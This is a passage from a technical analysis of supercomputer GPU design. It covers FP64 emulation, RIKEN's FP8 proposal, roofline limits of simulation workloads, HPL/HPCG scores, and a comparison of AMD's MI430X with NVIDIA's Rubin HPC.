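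The system also addresses part of Malaya's complaint about IEEE 754, the floating-point standard. If a weather model produces a NaN and passes it to a matrix multiplication, the scan detects it and native FP64 passes it on correctly. But emulation doesn't always create a NaN where native arithmetic would. If a sum contains two terms of opposite sign, each too large for FP64, native arithmetic turns them into plus and minus infinity and adds them to get NaN. Emulation may cancel them and return an ordinary number. That number can be right, but the programmer loses a warning that a value in the model has grown out of control. The software also doesn't distinguish positive from negative zero.

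All of these safeguards depend on native FP64 units. If a large multiplication on a GB300 has to switch from emulation to native arithmetic, it slows from about 74 teraflops to 1.1. By NVIDIA's figures, it would slow from 200 to 33 on Rubin. Chips with weak native FP64 therefore gain the most speed from emulation but also slow down the most when it fails.

### RIKEN's proposal to rely on FP8

Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's Center for Computational Science, wants to use emulation for much more than matrix multiplication. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, first released in June 2026, he proposes FP8 units as the main hardware for FP64 science. According to ServerNews' *FP64 — это не Святой Грааль* (2026), he compares FP64 units to Formula 1 cars that he wants to replace with many electric bicycles.

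His argument starts from a well-known list of computing patterns that recur across science, including dense and sparse matrices, grids and Fourier transforms. If programmers can rewrite each pattern as FP8 matrix multiplications, they can rewrite the applications built from those patterns too. AI companies are already paying for the FP8 units, which sit idle during ordinary FP64 work.

NVIDIA engineers Bayraktar, Gunnels and Caday reviewed an early version of this argument and found a serious gap. Matsuoka had left out the time it takes to convert inputs into remainders, which general-purpose units have to do instead of Tensor Cores. Multiplying two matrices of size 16,384 spreads the time to convert each entry over 16,384 uses, but multiplying a matrix by a single vector uses each matrix entry only once.

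The reviewers estimated that emulation could match native FP64 in the single-vector case only if conversion took fewer than about seven integer instructions per divisor. With 12 divisors, that is still about 84 instructions to prepare an entry for one multiplication and one addition. Matsuoka accepted the point, and in his September revision he assigned sparse matrix-vector products and dense single-vector products to native FP64, given today's software.

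Many solvers apply the same sparse matrix repeatedly, so a program could convert it once and store the remainders. But the remainders take about 30 bytes per entry instead of 8, and the GPU must read them from memory every time. Matsuoka estimates that this limits the speed to about 35 per cent of what the memory could otherwise support, unless the remainders fit in the chip's cache.

Fourier transforms, which break a signal or field into waves, are another exception. For a three-dimensional grid with 1,024 points on each side, he estimates that emulation on the B300 would take 63 to 87 milliseconds, somewhat faster than the chip's native units. If the chip's arithmetic were fast enough, the transform would take only the 12.9 milliseconds needed to move the data. He thinks modest hardware changes, such as restoring the INT8 units and adding a circuit that converts numbers as they arrive from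 memory, could close most of the gap.

The revised claim is much narrower than the title. Matsuoka now calls FP8 a candidate for most of the multiplication work in programs dominated by matrices, and he keeps native FP64 as a fallback. His performance figures are mostly projections from a model, which puts the ceiling for emulated FP64 at 135 teraflops on the B300 and 473 on Rubin. Including conversion lowers the Rubin figure to about 235 teraflops for large square matrices. With 12 divisors, AMD measured up to 74 teraflops on the GB300, or 55 per cent of the modelled B300 ceiling.

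RIKEN is developing its next supercomputer with NVIDIA, so Matsuoka has a practical reason to make FP8 work. His proposal is still useful for deciding what to build because, if a small conversion circuit could replace a large FP64 array, NVIDIA could serve many scientific programs with little extra chip area. Matsuoka expects the circuit to be much smaller than the array, but he hasn't yet measured its size or power use. Until someone does, native FP64 is the safer choice for sparse and single-vector work.

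### Does emulation suit less than 10 per cent of HPC?

AMD is right that emulation can't speed up most kinds of simulation program, but its figure of "less than 10 per cent" rests on little evidence. Świrydowicz and colleagues found that only one of their eleven applications and benchmarks is dominated by FP64 matrix multiplication. That is 9 per cent, which is probably where AMD's figure comes from.

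Of the eleven programs, the one that depends mainly on matrix multiplication is almost certainly AMD's version of HPL, the dense-matrix benchmark used to rank the TOP500 supercomputers. Two others are benchmarks for memory bandwidth and sparse matrices. None of the remaining eight depends mainly on matrix multiplication, so AMD could have claimed 0 per cent by leaving out the three benchmarks. If it had included three quantum chemistry codes, the share might have been above 20 per cent.

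The sample contains no program that calculates the behaviour of electrons in molecules or materials. Such calculations are a large field that uses dense matrices heavily, and NVIDIA emphasizes this kind of work when it promotes emulation. The sample includes molecular dynamics, but that method moves atoms according to simple force formulas and needs little dense matrix arithmetic.

Older research supports AMD's general point. In 2021, Domke and colleagues examined scientific software, benchmarks and records of past supercomputer jobs to see how much dedicated matrix hardware would help, and concluded that it would benefit HPC less than enthusiasts hoped. Their study preceded the fast INT8 and FP8 versions of the Ozaki scheme, but those versions don't change how many programs use matrix multiplication.

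Programmers can sometimes change that by rewriting an algorithm. High-order finite-element programs, two of which are in AMD's sample, divide an object into elements and apply a chain of small matrix products to each. Emulation normally performs poorly on small matrices because of the conversions. *You Only Convert Twice* (2026) applies the remainder version to such chains, with the aim of converting only at the beginning and end. It also describes related work on emulated Fourier transforms. If these methods prove fast in full applications, emulation will suit more programs.

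Even a program that depends on matrix multiplication gains less than the headline speedups. On the RTX Pro 6000, emulation made multiplication up to 13.2 times as fast, but QR factorization, which consists mostly of multiplication, ran only up to 3.7 times as fast. If a chemistry program spends 60 per cent of its time multiplying matrices, and emulation makes that part 3.6 times as fast, as on the B200, the whole program runs only about 1.8 times as fast because the rest takes as long as before.

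A better estimate would need records of how much time supercomputers spend in matrix routines and how large the matrices are. A laboratory can collect these records for its own programs, and would learn far more from them than from AMD's percentage.

### Does emulation triple memory use?

The claim about memory is easier to check, because AMD's engineers recorded how much workspace RIKEN's code requested. At each position in a square matrix, the three FP64 matrices (two inputs and the result) take up 3 × 8 = 24 bytes. Emulation stores the following in addition:

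| Version | First input | Second input | Result | Temporary products | Extra bytes | Total compared with native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 slices (7) | 7 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 18 | 1.75 times |
| INT8 remainders (16) | 16 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 52 | 3.2 times |
| FP8 remainders (12) | 30 | 30 | 24 | 12 | 96 | 5 times |

The totals for remainders match AMD's measurements. The breakdown is reconstructed from the method Uchino and colleagues describe. The row for slices is an estimate that assumes the program adds each product directly into the result.

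AMD's factor of three is therefore correct for INT8 remainders but too low for FP8 remainders, which take up five times the memory of a native multiplication. Rubin has too little INT8 capacity to use INT8 remainders, so the memory overhead is worse for NVIDIA than AMD claimed. The estimate for slices is close to the factor of two that Malaya gave in January, so AMD's two figures may refer to different versions of the scheme.

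FP8 needs so much space because the program stores each remainder as two or three FP8 numbers. Six of the divisors need two per entry and the other six need three, which adds up to 30 bytes per entry. Each of those numbers has exponent bits that the method doesn't use.

The extra memory that emulation needs can stop a calculation. AMD's test on the B200 ran out of memory at a matrix size of 40,960, although the original matrices take up only about 40 gigabytes.

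Programmers can cut the memory that emulation needs by about half. In March, Uchino and colleagues calculated that FP8 emulation needed 55 gigabytes of workspace for matrices of size 16,384. The version AMD tested a few months later needed about 26, apparently because it reuses the space for temporary products.

They also suggest computing the result in blocks. To fill a block of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, the program needs only 4,096 rows of the first matrix and 4,096 columns of the second. At size 40,960 with 16 INT8 divisors, this would reduce the workspace from more than 80 gigabytes to about 6. Total memory use would then be about 14 per cent higher than with native FP64, instead of three times as high. With FP8, it would be about 27 per cent higher.

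Working in blocks takes some extra time because the program has to convert parts of the matrices more than once. Blocks of this size are still large enough for emulation to beat native FP64 on the B200 if the sums are long. Memory use therefore seriously limits programs that call the current RIKEN code on very large matrices, but it is a weak reason to build native FP64 hardware.

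## Is simulation limited by arithmetic or by moving data?

Faster FP64 arithmetic, native or emulated, speeds up a program only if arithmetic is the bottleneck. In its case for Rubin HPC, NVIDIA assumes that simulations are limited mostly by moving data, which is true of most simulations on today's GPUs. But a sizeable minority do enough arithmetic to need fast FP64 units, and that minority is larger on chips with fewer such units.

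### The roofline model

A program has to fetch its data from memory and calculate with it. A GPU does both at once, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

This is the roofline model, which *Energy-Aware Performance Characterization of Kokkos Kernels Across Precision Levels* (2026) credits to Williams and colleagues. On a graph of speed against arithmetic intensity (operations per byte moved), the speed limit rises in a straight line and then goes flat, like a roof. The corner, called the ridge point, is at the intensity equal to the peak arithmetic rate divided by the memory bandwidth. Programs with an intensity below the ridge point are limited by memory bandwidth, and those above it by arithmetic.

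| GPU | FP64 vector rate (teraflops) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Ridge point (operations per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 1.2 | 8 | 0.15 |
| MI455X | 5 | 23.3 | 0.21 |
| Rubin | 33 | 19.2 | 1.7 |
| B200 | 40 | 8 | 5 |
| MI355X | 78.6 | 8 | 9.8 |
| MI430X | 288 | 23.3 | 12.4 |

The same program can therefore wait for memory on one chip and for arithmetic on another. (The Rubin row uses NVIDIA's reduced bandwidth figure. With the original 22 terabytes per second, the ridge point would be 1.5.)

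Real programs stay below the roofline, partly because chips rarely reach their advertised peaks. *Towards Portability at Scale* (2025) profiles a shallow-water flow solver on GPUs from several makers. It first measured the NVIDIA and AMD peaks with a tool that runs long series of multiply-and-add operations.

### A sparse matrix and a dense one

Multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector x is the standard example of a calculation limited by data movement. In the best case, where the values of x are already in the chip's cache, each matrix entry requires 12 bytes of memory traffic, 8 for the number and 4 for its column. The program does two operations with each entry, so the intensity is 2/12, or one-sixth of an operation per byte.

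At 19.2 terabytes per second, Rubin can do this at no more than 3.2 teraflops, about a tenth of its native FP64 rate. The original bandwidth would have allowed 3.7. The MI430X can reach 3.9 teraflops, little more than 1 per cent of its 288-teraflop FP64 rate. Its extra FP64 units don't help here, so it is faster than Rubin only by the 21 per cent difference in memory bandwidth.

Multiplying dense matrices is instead limited by arithmetic. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns takes 2n³ operations. The three matrices, including the result, occupy 24n² bytes, so if each crosses the memory link once, the calculation performs n/12 operations per byte moved. At n = 4,096, that is 341 operations per byte. Rubin's memory could supply data for more than 6,500 teraflops of such work, but its native units can perform only 33. The MI430X would be 8.7 times as fast, provided its unpublished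 matrix rate is at least as high as its vector rate.

A GPU can't hold whole matrices of this size close to its cores, so it computes the result in blocks and reads parts of the inputs several times. Blocks of 128 by 128 still give 16 operations per byte, which is above every ridge point in the table.

Programmers can sometimes raise the intensity of sparse work too. If a program multiplies the same matrix by eight vectors at once, it reads each entry once and uses it eight times, which gives up to 1.3 operations per byte instead of 0.17. NVIDIA says fluid dynamics, seismic exploration and other fields rely on such products. Storing the entries in FP32, where that is accurate enough, cuts the traffic from 12 bytes per entry to 8 and makes the multiplication up to 1.5 times as fast on any of these chips.

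### The four routines NVIDIA names

In their simplest forms, all four routines that NVIDIA says Rubin HPC will speed up fall below Rubin's ridge point:

| Routine | Operations per byte | Limit on Rubin (teraflops) | Limit on MI430X (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of a list (a reduction) | 0.13 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Sparse matrix times vector | 0.17 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Heat in a bar (a stencil) | 0.31 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
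| Heat in a solid block (a stencil) | 0.56 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Sorting | almost none | – | – |

A stencil reads memory in a regular order. The heat formula for a bar does five operations per cell, and the version for a solid block, where each cell has six neighbours, does nine. If the cache holds the neighbours, each cell requires moving 16 bytes, 8 to read the old temperature and 8 to write the new one. But in a block with 1,000 cells along each side, the cells directly above and below are 8 megabytes away in memory. If the cache can't hold the layers in between, the program has to read every cell from memory three times, which doubles the traffic and halves the speed.

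Simulations with longer equations can be limited by arithmetic instead. At 16 bytes per cell, a stencil reaches Rubin's ridge point at about 28 operations per cell and the MI430X's at about 198. The equations for air flow can easily take more than 28 operations, but they also read more quantities per cell, which lowers their arithmetic intensity.

Reductions also read memory in order, but their last steps leave cores idle. To add a billion numbers, a GPU adds them in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on for 30 rounds. Each round has half as much work as the one before, so the final rounds occupy only a few cores. When thousands of GPUs share the calculation, they must also combine their totals over the network. Many equation solvers need this combined total before starting the next step, so every GPU waits for it.

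Sorting involves almost no floating-point arithmetic. A common method, radix sort, groups numbers by 8 bits at a time, so 64-bit numbers take eight passes. Each pass reads the list in order but writes to 256 different places. Sorting a billion numbers this way moves 128 gigabytes, which takes Rubin 6.7 milliseconds at full memory speed.

Memory bandwidth may no longer be the main limit on sorting and analytics. *Over the Memory Wall, Into the Instruction Wall* (2026) studies cuDF, NVIDIA's library for processing tables of data, on GPUs with memory bandwidths from 300 to 4,022 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth has grown so much that the bottleneck is now the rate at which the cores can issue instructions. More CUDA cores would raise that rate directly, so sorting and analytics are a better argument for 50,000 cores than the climate and engineering programs NVIDIA mentions first.

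### Why scattered reads leave cores waiting

A GPU runs threads, the parallel strands of a program, in groups of 32, and fetches data from memory in 32-byte pieces. A group that reads 32 neighbouring FP64 numbers uses every byte fetched, but if the numbers are scattered, three-quarters of each piece can be wasted.

Waiting for memory causes further losses. If a read takes 700 nanoseconds, Rubin must have 13.4 megabytes in transit at all times to receive 19.2 terabytes per second. That is 420,000 pieces of 32 bytes, or 1,875 for each of its 224 multiprocessors. A sparse matrix makes it hard to keep that many requests in progress, because the program can't request x[90,412] until it has read the column number 90,412. It waits 700 nanoseconds for the column number and another 700 for the value.

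A table search is worse because each read depends on the one before. A Monte Carlo program that follows neutrons through a reactor uses a table to look up how likely a neutron of a given energy is to hit an atom. Finding the right line among a million by repeated halving takes about 20 reads. At 700 nanoseconds per read, the search takes about 14 microseconds, during which the thread does almost no arithmetic.

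### What sparse data acceleration could be

Since NVIDIA hasn't explained the feature, how it works is a matter of conjecture. Hardware could reduce the waste in several ways:

- A copying unit could read the list of column numbers, fetch the values and pack them side by side near the cores, so that threads wouldn't have to wait for each address. Rubin already has a unit that moves regular blocks of data in this way, the Tensor Memory Accelerator. NVIDIA could extend it to scattered data.
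- The memory system could collect requests from many threads and fetch each piece once, even if several threads need different numbers from it.
- A larger cache could keep more of x on the chip.
- The chip could store column numbers in compressed form. Cutting them from 4 bytes to 2 would reduce the traffic per entry from 12 bytes to 10.

Fetching only the 8 bytes a program needs would be harder, because HBM delivers data in 32-byte bursts. NVIDIA would have to change the memory as well as the GPU.

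The copying unit fits NVIDIA's list best. Stencils and reductions don't scatter their reads, so a circuit built only for sparse matrices wouldn't help them, while a better general way of moving data could help all four. This is an inference from a short list, and NVIDIA may have grouped several unrelated improvements under one name.

The roofline limits the gain from any such mechanism. In the worst case described earlier, each sparse matrix entry requires moving 44 bytes, and perfect handling of x would reduce that to 12, a speedup of 3.7 times. A program that already finds x in the cache would gain nothing from better fetching. Programs that use matrices from regular grids are often close to this, because neighbouring cells use many of the same values. Programs with irregular data, such as the links in a graph, have more to gain.

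The sparsity that NVIDIA advertises for AI is a different technique, called structured sparsity. NVIDIA says Rubin compresses the scores that a language model calculates when it compares the words of a text. The hardware keeps two of every four numbers and notes their positions. From (0.1, 3, 0.02, 5), it might keep 3 and 5. Because every group of four loses exactly two numbers, the data stay in a regular order and the Tensor Cores can skip half the multiplications.

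A simulation can't use that pattern. In the sparse matrix for heat in a solid block of a billion cells, each row has seven nonzero entries and 999,999,993 zeros. Keeping two of every four numbers would mean storing half a billion entries per row. A simulation also usually needs every nonzero entry, whereas AI models tolerate the loss of small values.

### HPL and HPCG

The HPL and HPCG benchmarks show how large the gap between arithmetic and memory performance is in practice. HPL solves a dense system of equations, while HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient) solves a sparse one with 27 nonzero entries in most rows. HPCG spends its time on sparse matrix operations and reductions.

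The top ten machines on the November 2026 list are the same as in June (TOP500, 2026). The table's scores come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), except those for Hangang, a new Korean machine, which come from 翁 (2026), *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*.

| Machine | Main processor | HPL (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as a share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | LX2 (CPU) | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
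| El Capitan, US | AMD MI300A | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier, US | AMD MI250X | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora, US | Intel GPU Max | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku, Japan | A64FX (CPU) | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |
| Alps, Switzerland | NVIDIA Grace Hopper | 435 | 3.7 | 0.8% |
| Hangang, South Korea | NVIDIA Grace Hopper | 343 | 4.3 | 1.3% |
| CHIE-4, Japan | NVIDIA B200 | 135 | 3.8 | 2.8% |

The four fastest machines on HPL all run about 99 per cent slower on HPCG. LineShine reaches 80 per cent of its theoretical peak on HPL, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), but only 0.8 per cent on HPCG. Fugaku, which dates from 2020, has a quarter of El Capitan's HPL score but 92 per cent of its HPCG score. Fugaku's processors have much more memory bandwidth per teraflops than El Capitan's.

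CHIE-4's HPCG result provides a direct check of the roofline model. The machine's core count corresponds to 4,088 B200 GPUs, which averaged 0.92 teraflops each. At 8 terabytes per second and one-sixth of an operation per byte, the limit is 1.33 teraflops per GPU. CHIE-4 therefore reached 69 per cent of the limit, which is plausible for a program that also has to communicate between GPUs.

Alps has 10,400 Grace Hoppers by the same calculation. Each reached 41.8 teraflops on HPL and 0.35 on HPCG, while each B200 in CHIE-4 reached 33.1 and 0.92. From one generation to the next, speed per GPU fell by a fifth on HPL and rose 2.6-fold on HPCG. The B200's memory is about twice as fast, which explains most of the rise. Tuning probably accounts for the rest, since Hangang, which uses the same processor as Alps, has an HPCG-to-HPL ratio about 1.5 times as high.

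These results support NVIDIA's view that data movement can matter more than FP64 units. But most real programs fall between HPCG, which is deliberately close to the worst case, and HPL, which is close to the best.

### What limits real programs

*Double-precision FPUs in High-Performance Computing* (2018) profiled 20 proxy apps, small programs that reproduce the main calculation of larger ones. Arithmetic limited only six of them, and one of those, a genomics program called NGSA, depended on integer rather than floating-point units. The weather proxy reached about 6 per cent of the processor's peak because it mostly waited for memory. The processors in that study are now old, but newer work on GPUs has found similar results.

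Memory bandwidth limited AGILE, an astrophysics program, on both NVIDIA's A100 and AMD's MI250X. The MI250X has roughly four times the A100's peak FP64 rate, but *Astrophysics on GPUs* (2026) reports that AGILE gained nothing from it because the two cards have similar bandwidth. The A100 has a much larger cache, so AGILE fetched less from memory and did 4.4 times as many operations per byte as on the MI250X. This ratio of operations to bytes, called arithmetic intensity, therefore depends on the chip as well as the program, and NVIDIA could help simulations considerably by enlarging the cache, without any special hardware for sparse data.

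In the widest recent survey, Świrydowicz and colleagues at AMD measured 47 workloads from eleven applications and benchmarks. Most fell below the ridge point of the MI355X, so memory limited them. AMD's engineers confirm the main premise of NVIDIA's case, but they also found a distinct group of workloads that needs native FP64.

A program limited by memory bandwidth on the MI355X may be limited by arithmetic on a chip with fewer FP64 units. The ridge point is 9.8 operations per byte on the MI355X and 1.7 on Rubin, so programs between those values would be limited by memory on the first and by arithmetic on the second. AGILE is probably one of them, because on the A100 it ran close to the ridge point of about five or six operations per byte. At a similar intensity on Rubin, it would reach the FP64 limit of 33 teraflops, while the memory could support about 100.

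A program that is limited by memory on the MI355X but by arithmetic on Rubin isn't always slower on Rubin, because Rubin's memory is 2.4 times as fast. At three operations per byte, Rubin is limited by arithmetic but can still reach 33 teraflops, compared with 24 for the MI355X. The MI355X is faster only above 4.1 operations per byte. The B300 is so short of FP64 arithmetic that it would limit even sparse matrix multiplication, a textbook example of a memory-limited program. The B300's memory could support 1.33 teraflops on that program, but its FP64 units reach only about 1.2.

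Several programs clearly need a high FP64 rate:

- HPL, by design.
- Many programs that calculate the behaviour of electrons in molecules and materials, because of their dense matrices.
- HiOp, a library for optimization problems, when the matrices are large. *Porting the Nonlinear Optimization Library HiOp to Accelerator-Based Hardware Architectures* (2026) reports 4.2 teraflops, 60 per cent of the GPU's FP64 peak, on a matrix of size 20,000. Its simple loops, by contrast, waited for memory.
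- GMGPolar, an equation solver for fusion plasma. It recalculates matrix entries when it needs them instead of storing them, which replaces memory traffic with arithmetic. *Memory- and compute-optimized geometric multigrid GMGPolar for curvilinear coordinate representations* (2025) found that memory didn't limit it on an Intel processor with a ridge point of 4.6.

Direct sparse solvers are also partly limited by arithmetic. They eliminate a system's unknowns one after another, which fills in many of the zeros, and collect the resulting numbers into small dense matrices. NVIDIA's *HPC / Scientific Computing* (2026) lists structural mechanics and fluid dynamics among the fields that must solve sparse systems. A company that tests car bodies with a direct solver may need both fast memory and fast FP64.

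Molecular dynamics is a borderline case. Suppose each atom has 50 neighbours and the force from each takes 25 operations, making 1,250 operations per atom. If the neighbours' positions are in the cache, the program moves about 250 bytes per atom, for its position, force and neighbour list. That is five operations per byte, which is above Rubin's ridge point and below the MI430X's. However, some popular programs, including GROMACS, calculate these forces in FP32 by default, so a higher FP64 rate would do little for them.

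### Which programs would gain from each design

NVIDIA's design should suit programs that do little arithmetic per byte, such as sparse iterative solvers, simple stencils, Monte Carlo lookups, sorting and data analytics. How much they gain depends on Rubin HPC's memory bandwidth, which NVIDIA has not published. If bandwidth and FP64 rate both rose in proportion to the core count, the chip would have about 33.5 terabytes per second and 58 teraflops. It would then be up to 44 per cent faster than the MI430X on programs with fewer than about 2.5 operations per byte, and slower on the rest. The lead could be larger on programs that make scattered reads if the sparse data feature works well.

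AMD's design suits programs that do more arithmetic per byte of data. At five operations per byte, roughly the level of the molecular dynamics example, the MI430X's limit is 3.5 times Rubin's, and at 12.4 operations per byte or more it is 8.7 times Rubin's. Programs below Rubin's ridge point gain only the 21 per cent from faster memory. Emulation could close much of the gap for large dense matrices, but not for GMGPolar or for forces between atoms, which aren't large matrix multiplications.

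NVIDIA's argument about AI agents involves simulations that need both fast arithmetic and fast data movement. Agents that look for new materials often rely on neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. According to NVIDIA, training such a network takes tens to hundreds of millions of results from density functional theory, a method for calculating how electrons behave. These calculations combine Fourier transforms, which need bandwidth, with dense matrix multiplication, which needs arithmetic, so a chip that improved only data movement would speed up just part of them.

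Some programs would gain little from either chip. *ScalSALE* (2022) classifies simulations on irregular grids as limited by delay, because they depend on how quickly small messages cross the network. Regular grids have the same problem when a laboratory spreads them over too many GPUs. Suppose a climate model with a billion cells runs on 10,000 GPUs, so each GPU holds 100,000 cells, with ten quantities per cell. Rubin could read and write all of that data in 0.8 microseconds. If the messages to neighbouring GPUs then take 5 microseconds, doubling the memory speed would shorten each step by only 7 per cent, and doubling the FP64 rate might not shorten it at all.

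## Is AMD ahead? The press comparison tested

On 18 November, two days after NVIDIA announced Rubin HPC, the French technology site Clubic wrote in a headline that AMD had already taken a lead (Guyot, 2026, *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre*). The summary below it compared Rubin HPC, due in 2028, with the MI430X, due in 2027.

Other outlets made narrower comparisons. TechSpot pointed out that NVIDIA hadn't given an FP64 figure while AMD was promoting much stronger FP64 performance, but didn't name a winner. ServerNews treated it as a fact that NVIDIA lags behind AMD in high-precision work, and wrote that investors need to know whether Rubin HPC, a formal return to traditional HPC, will narrow the gap. Kampman, at Tom's Hardware, led with the record number of CUDA cores. *Nvidia stellt Rubin HPC mit über 50.000 CUDA-Kernen vor* (Dobler, 2026) compared that number only with the count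 for NVIDIA's current Rubin. Comparing core counts with AMD's would be meaningless, because AMD counts large compute blocks, of which the MI430X has 256, while NVIDIA counts individual arithmetic units.

On the day of the announcement, Peddie (2026), in *AMD and Rubin demand careful comparisons*, set out what buyers need: measured performance on their own workloads, energy consumption and quotations from suppliers. Peddie was comparing two AI chips, the MI455X and the current Rubin, but the same standard applies here. Nobody can meet it yet for the MI430X and Rubin HPC, since neither is on sale and neither company has published a price or power draw. Four simpler comparisons are possible:

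| | MI430X | Rubin HPC | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned release | 2027 | 2028 | AMD, if both companies keep their dates |
| Native FP64 vector rate | 288 teraflops, projected | not stated | very probably AMD, by an unknown margin |
| Supercomputers announced | three | none | AMD |
| Software | ROCm | CUDA | NVIDIA in size; effect on simulation speed unknown |

### Delivery dates

Neither company has named a month, so the two releases could be anywhere from a few weeks to almost two years apart. If the MI430X arrives in the first half of 2027, the gap will be at least six months.

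AMD's date for the MI430X seems to have slipped once already. Two reports on the company's analyst day in late 2025, Mujtaba's *AMD All-Set To Battle NVIDIA’s AI Dominance With Instinct MI400* (2025) and HotHardware's *AMD Instinct MI450 Is Coming In 2026 To Challenge NVIDIA's Vera Rubin*, listed both the MI455X and the MI430X for 2026. AMD did launch the MI455X in July 2026, but it now gives 2027 as the date for the MI430X. Another one-year delay would move it to 2028, the same year as Rubin HPC.

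AMD has a good record with very large scientific machines, which makes a long delay less likely. Its GPUs power Frontier, the first exascale supercomputer, and El Capitan. Morgan (2026), in *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money*, calls AMD's roadmaps "absolutely trustworthy". Part of the evidence is AMD's recovery in server CPUs, from almost none of the market in 2015 to 46 per cent of current revenue from servers with x86 processors, which Intel also makes. The CPU recovery is weaker evidence about a specialized GPU whose date has already changed.

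Scientists also can't use a chip on the day it goes on sale. Oak Ridge will receive Discovery, its MI430X machine, in 2028, the year NVIDIA plans to ship Rubin HPC. A large Rubin HPC machine would probably start running some months after the first chips ship, so AMD's lead in working supercomputers could be longer or shorter than its lead in release dates.

### An estimate of Rubin HPC's FP64 rate

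AMD has published a double-precision (FP64) rate for the MI430X. NVIDIA hasn't published one for Rubin HPC, but we can estimate it from the core count if we assume the same rate per core as the current Rubin. That GPU delivers 33 teraflops of native FP64 from 28,672 CUDA cores, or about 1.15 gigaflops per core. At that rate, 50,000 cores would give about 58 teraflops, a fifth of the MI430X's projected 288.

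The estimate depends mostly on the ratio of FP64 units to CUDA cores, which NVIDIA has changed repeatedly. The table shows what 50,000 cores would deliver at each recent ratio and at one NVIDIA hasn't used. All rows assume Rubin's clock speed.

| FP64 vector rate compared with FP32 | NVIDIA GPUs with this ratio | Rubin HPC estimate (teraflops) | Share of the MI430X's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1/64 | B300 | 4 | 1% |
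| 1/4 | Rubin | 58 | 20% |
| 1/2 | A100, H100, B200 | 115 | 40% |
| equal | none | 230 | 80% |

Even if every CUDA core could do FP64 at full speed, Rubin HPC would need 25 per cent more cores or clock speed to match AMD's figure. AMD is therefore very likely to keep its lead in native vector FP64, unless the MI430X falls well short of its projection or NVIDIA radically changes its core design. A return to the old ratio of one half would still give NVIDIA's customers about 3.5 times Rubin's rate.

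NVIDIA's promise of "3x the performance of NVIDIA Blackwell", which Lilly reproduces, doesn't show which row is right, because the figure may refer to FP32. If NVIDIA meant three times the B200's FP64 rate, Rubin HPC would reach 120 teraflops, close to the estimate for a ratio of one half, and the MI430X would still be 2.4 times as fast.

Clock speed is another unknown. If each core performs two operations per clock cycle, Rubin needs a clock of about 2.3 gigahertz to reach its 130 teraflops of FP32. A Rubin GPU draws up to 1,800 watts in NVIDIA's science node, so a 50,000-core chip would need more than 3,100 watts if power rose in proportion to the number of cores. NVIDIA could avoid much of that increase by using a more efficient manufacturing process or fewer Tensor Cores, or it could slow the clock. At 1.8 gigahertz, the estimate of 58 teraflops would fall to 45.

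The estimate also applies only to the vector rate. The MI430X's 288 teraflops is a native vector rate, which a stencil or a force calculation can use, so it isn't comparable with Rubin's 200 teraflops of emulated double-precision matrix multiplication. Scaling the Rubin figure up by the same 74 per cent would give 349 teraflops, 21 per cent more than the MI430X's figure, but only for multiplying matrices. That scaling also assumes that NVIDIA increases Tensor Cores in the same proportion as CUDA cores, which it hasn't announced. A fair matrix comparison would need AMD's matrix rate, which is also unpublished.

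Some coverage has exaggerated AMD's lead by treating a peak rate as the speed of real programs. Mujtaba wrote in the headline of *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built* that the chip surpassed Rubin sixfold in "Classic-HPC Workloads". AMD was still projecting slightly more than 200 teraflops at the time, and its sixfold figure was a ratio of FP64 rates. For the many simulations limited by memory speed, the MI430X's advantage over Rubin is about 21 per cent, and its advantage over Rubin HPC is unknown.

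A laboratory with a fixed budget and power supply may also care more about how much simulation it gets per euro and per watt than per GPU. If one MI430X cost as much as two Rubin HPCs, a fivefold lead per chip would shrink to 2.5-fold per euro.

### Systems ordered

AMD's clearest lead is in orders. AMD says Alice Recoque, Herder and Discovery will use the MI430X, while NVIDIA has announced no customer for Rubin HPC.

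Some of this lead comes from timing, because AMD first described the MI430X a year before NVIDIA announced Rubin HPC, and laboratories choose suppliers years in advance. But AMD also had a buyer from the start, since it announced Alice Recoque in the same month it described the chip, while NVIDIA announced Rubin HPC without a buyer.

Orders for the current Rubin make NVIDIA look stronger. Three laboratories have chosen it for five systems, while AMD has named three systems for the MI430X. These counts don't reflect the size of the machines. But the orders show that AMD's lead in FP64 isn't enough by itself to win every contract, since the laboratories chose an NVIDIA chip with about a ninth of the FP64 rate that AMD now projects for the MI430X.

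Those same orders may make Rubin HPC harder to sell. Leibniz, NERSC and Los Alamos would be natural customers, but they have just committed to Rubin. If they replace their machines after about five years, most won't need new ones until after 2030. Oak Ridge will be in the same position with Discovery. NVIDIA will have to find laboratories whose machines are due for replacement in 2028 or 2029, persuade existing customers to add Rubin HPC nodes to their Rubin systems, or sell to companies.

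### Software

NVIDIA has far more software and programmers than AMD. In a press release that StorageNewsletter reprinted, NVIDIA counted more than 6 million developers and nearly 6,000 applications for CUDA. These totals cover every use of NVIDIA's GPUs, including AI, so they don't show how many simulation programs run better on NVIDIA's chips than on AMD's. The new CUDA-X science libraries are available now, as Deutscher reports, so NVIDIA can improve its scientific software for two years before Rubin HPC ships.

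Ian Buck, who runs NVIDIA's HPC business, argues that software matters more than having the faster chip. He gave an example from AI in a March press session, which Tom's Hardware transcribed in *GTC 2026* (2026). NVIDIA engineers spent four months optimizing the software for DeepSeek and similar language models, which then ran four times as fast on GPUs that customers already owned. The work took about 1.2 million GPU hours, equivalent to some 400 GPUs running continuously for four months.

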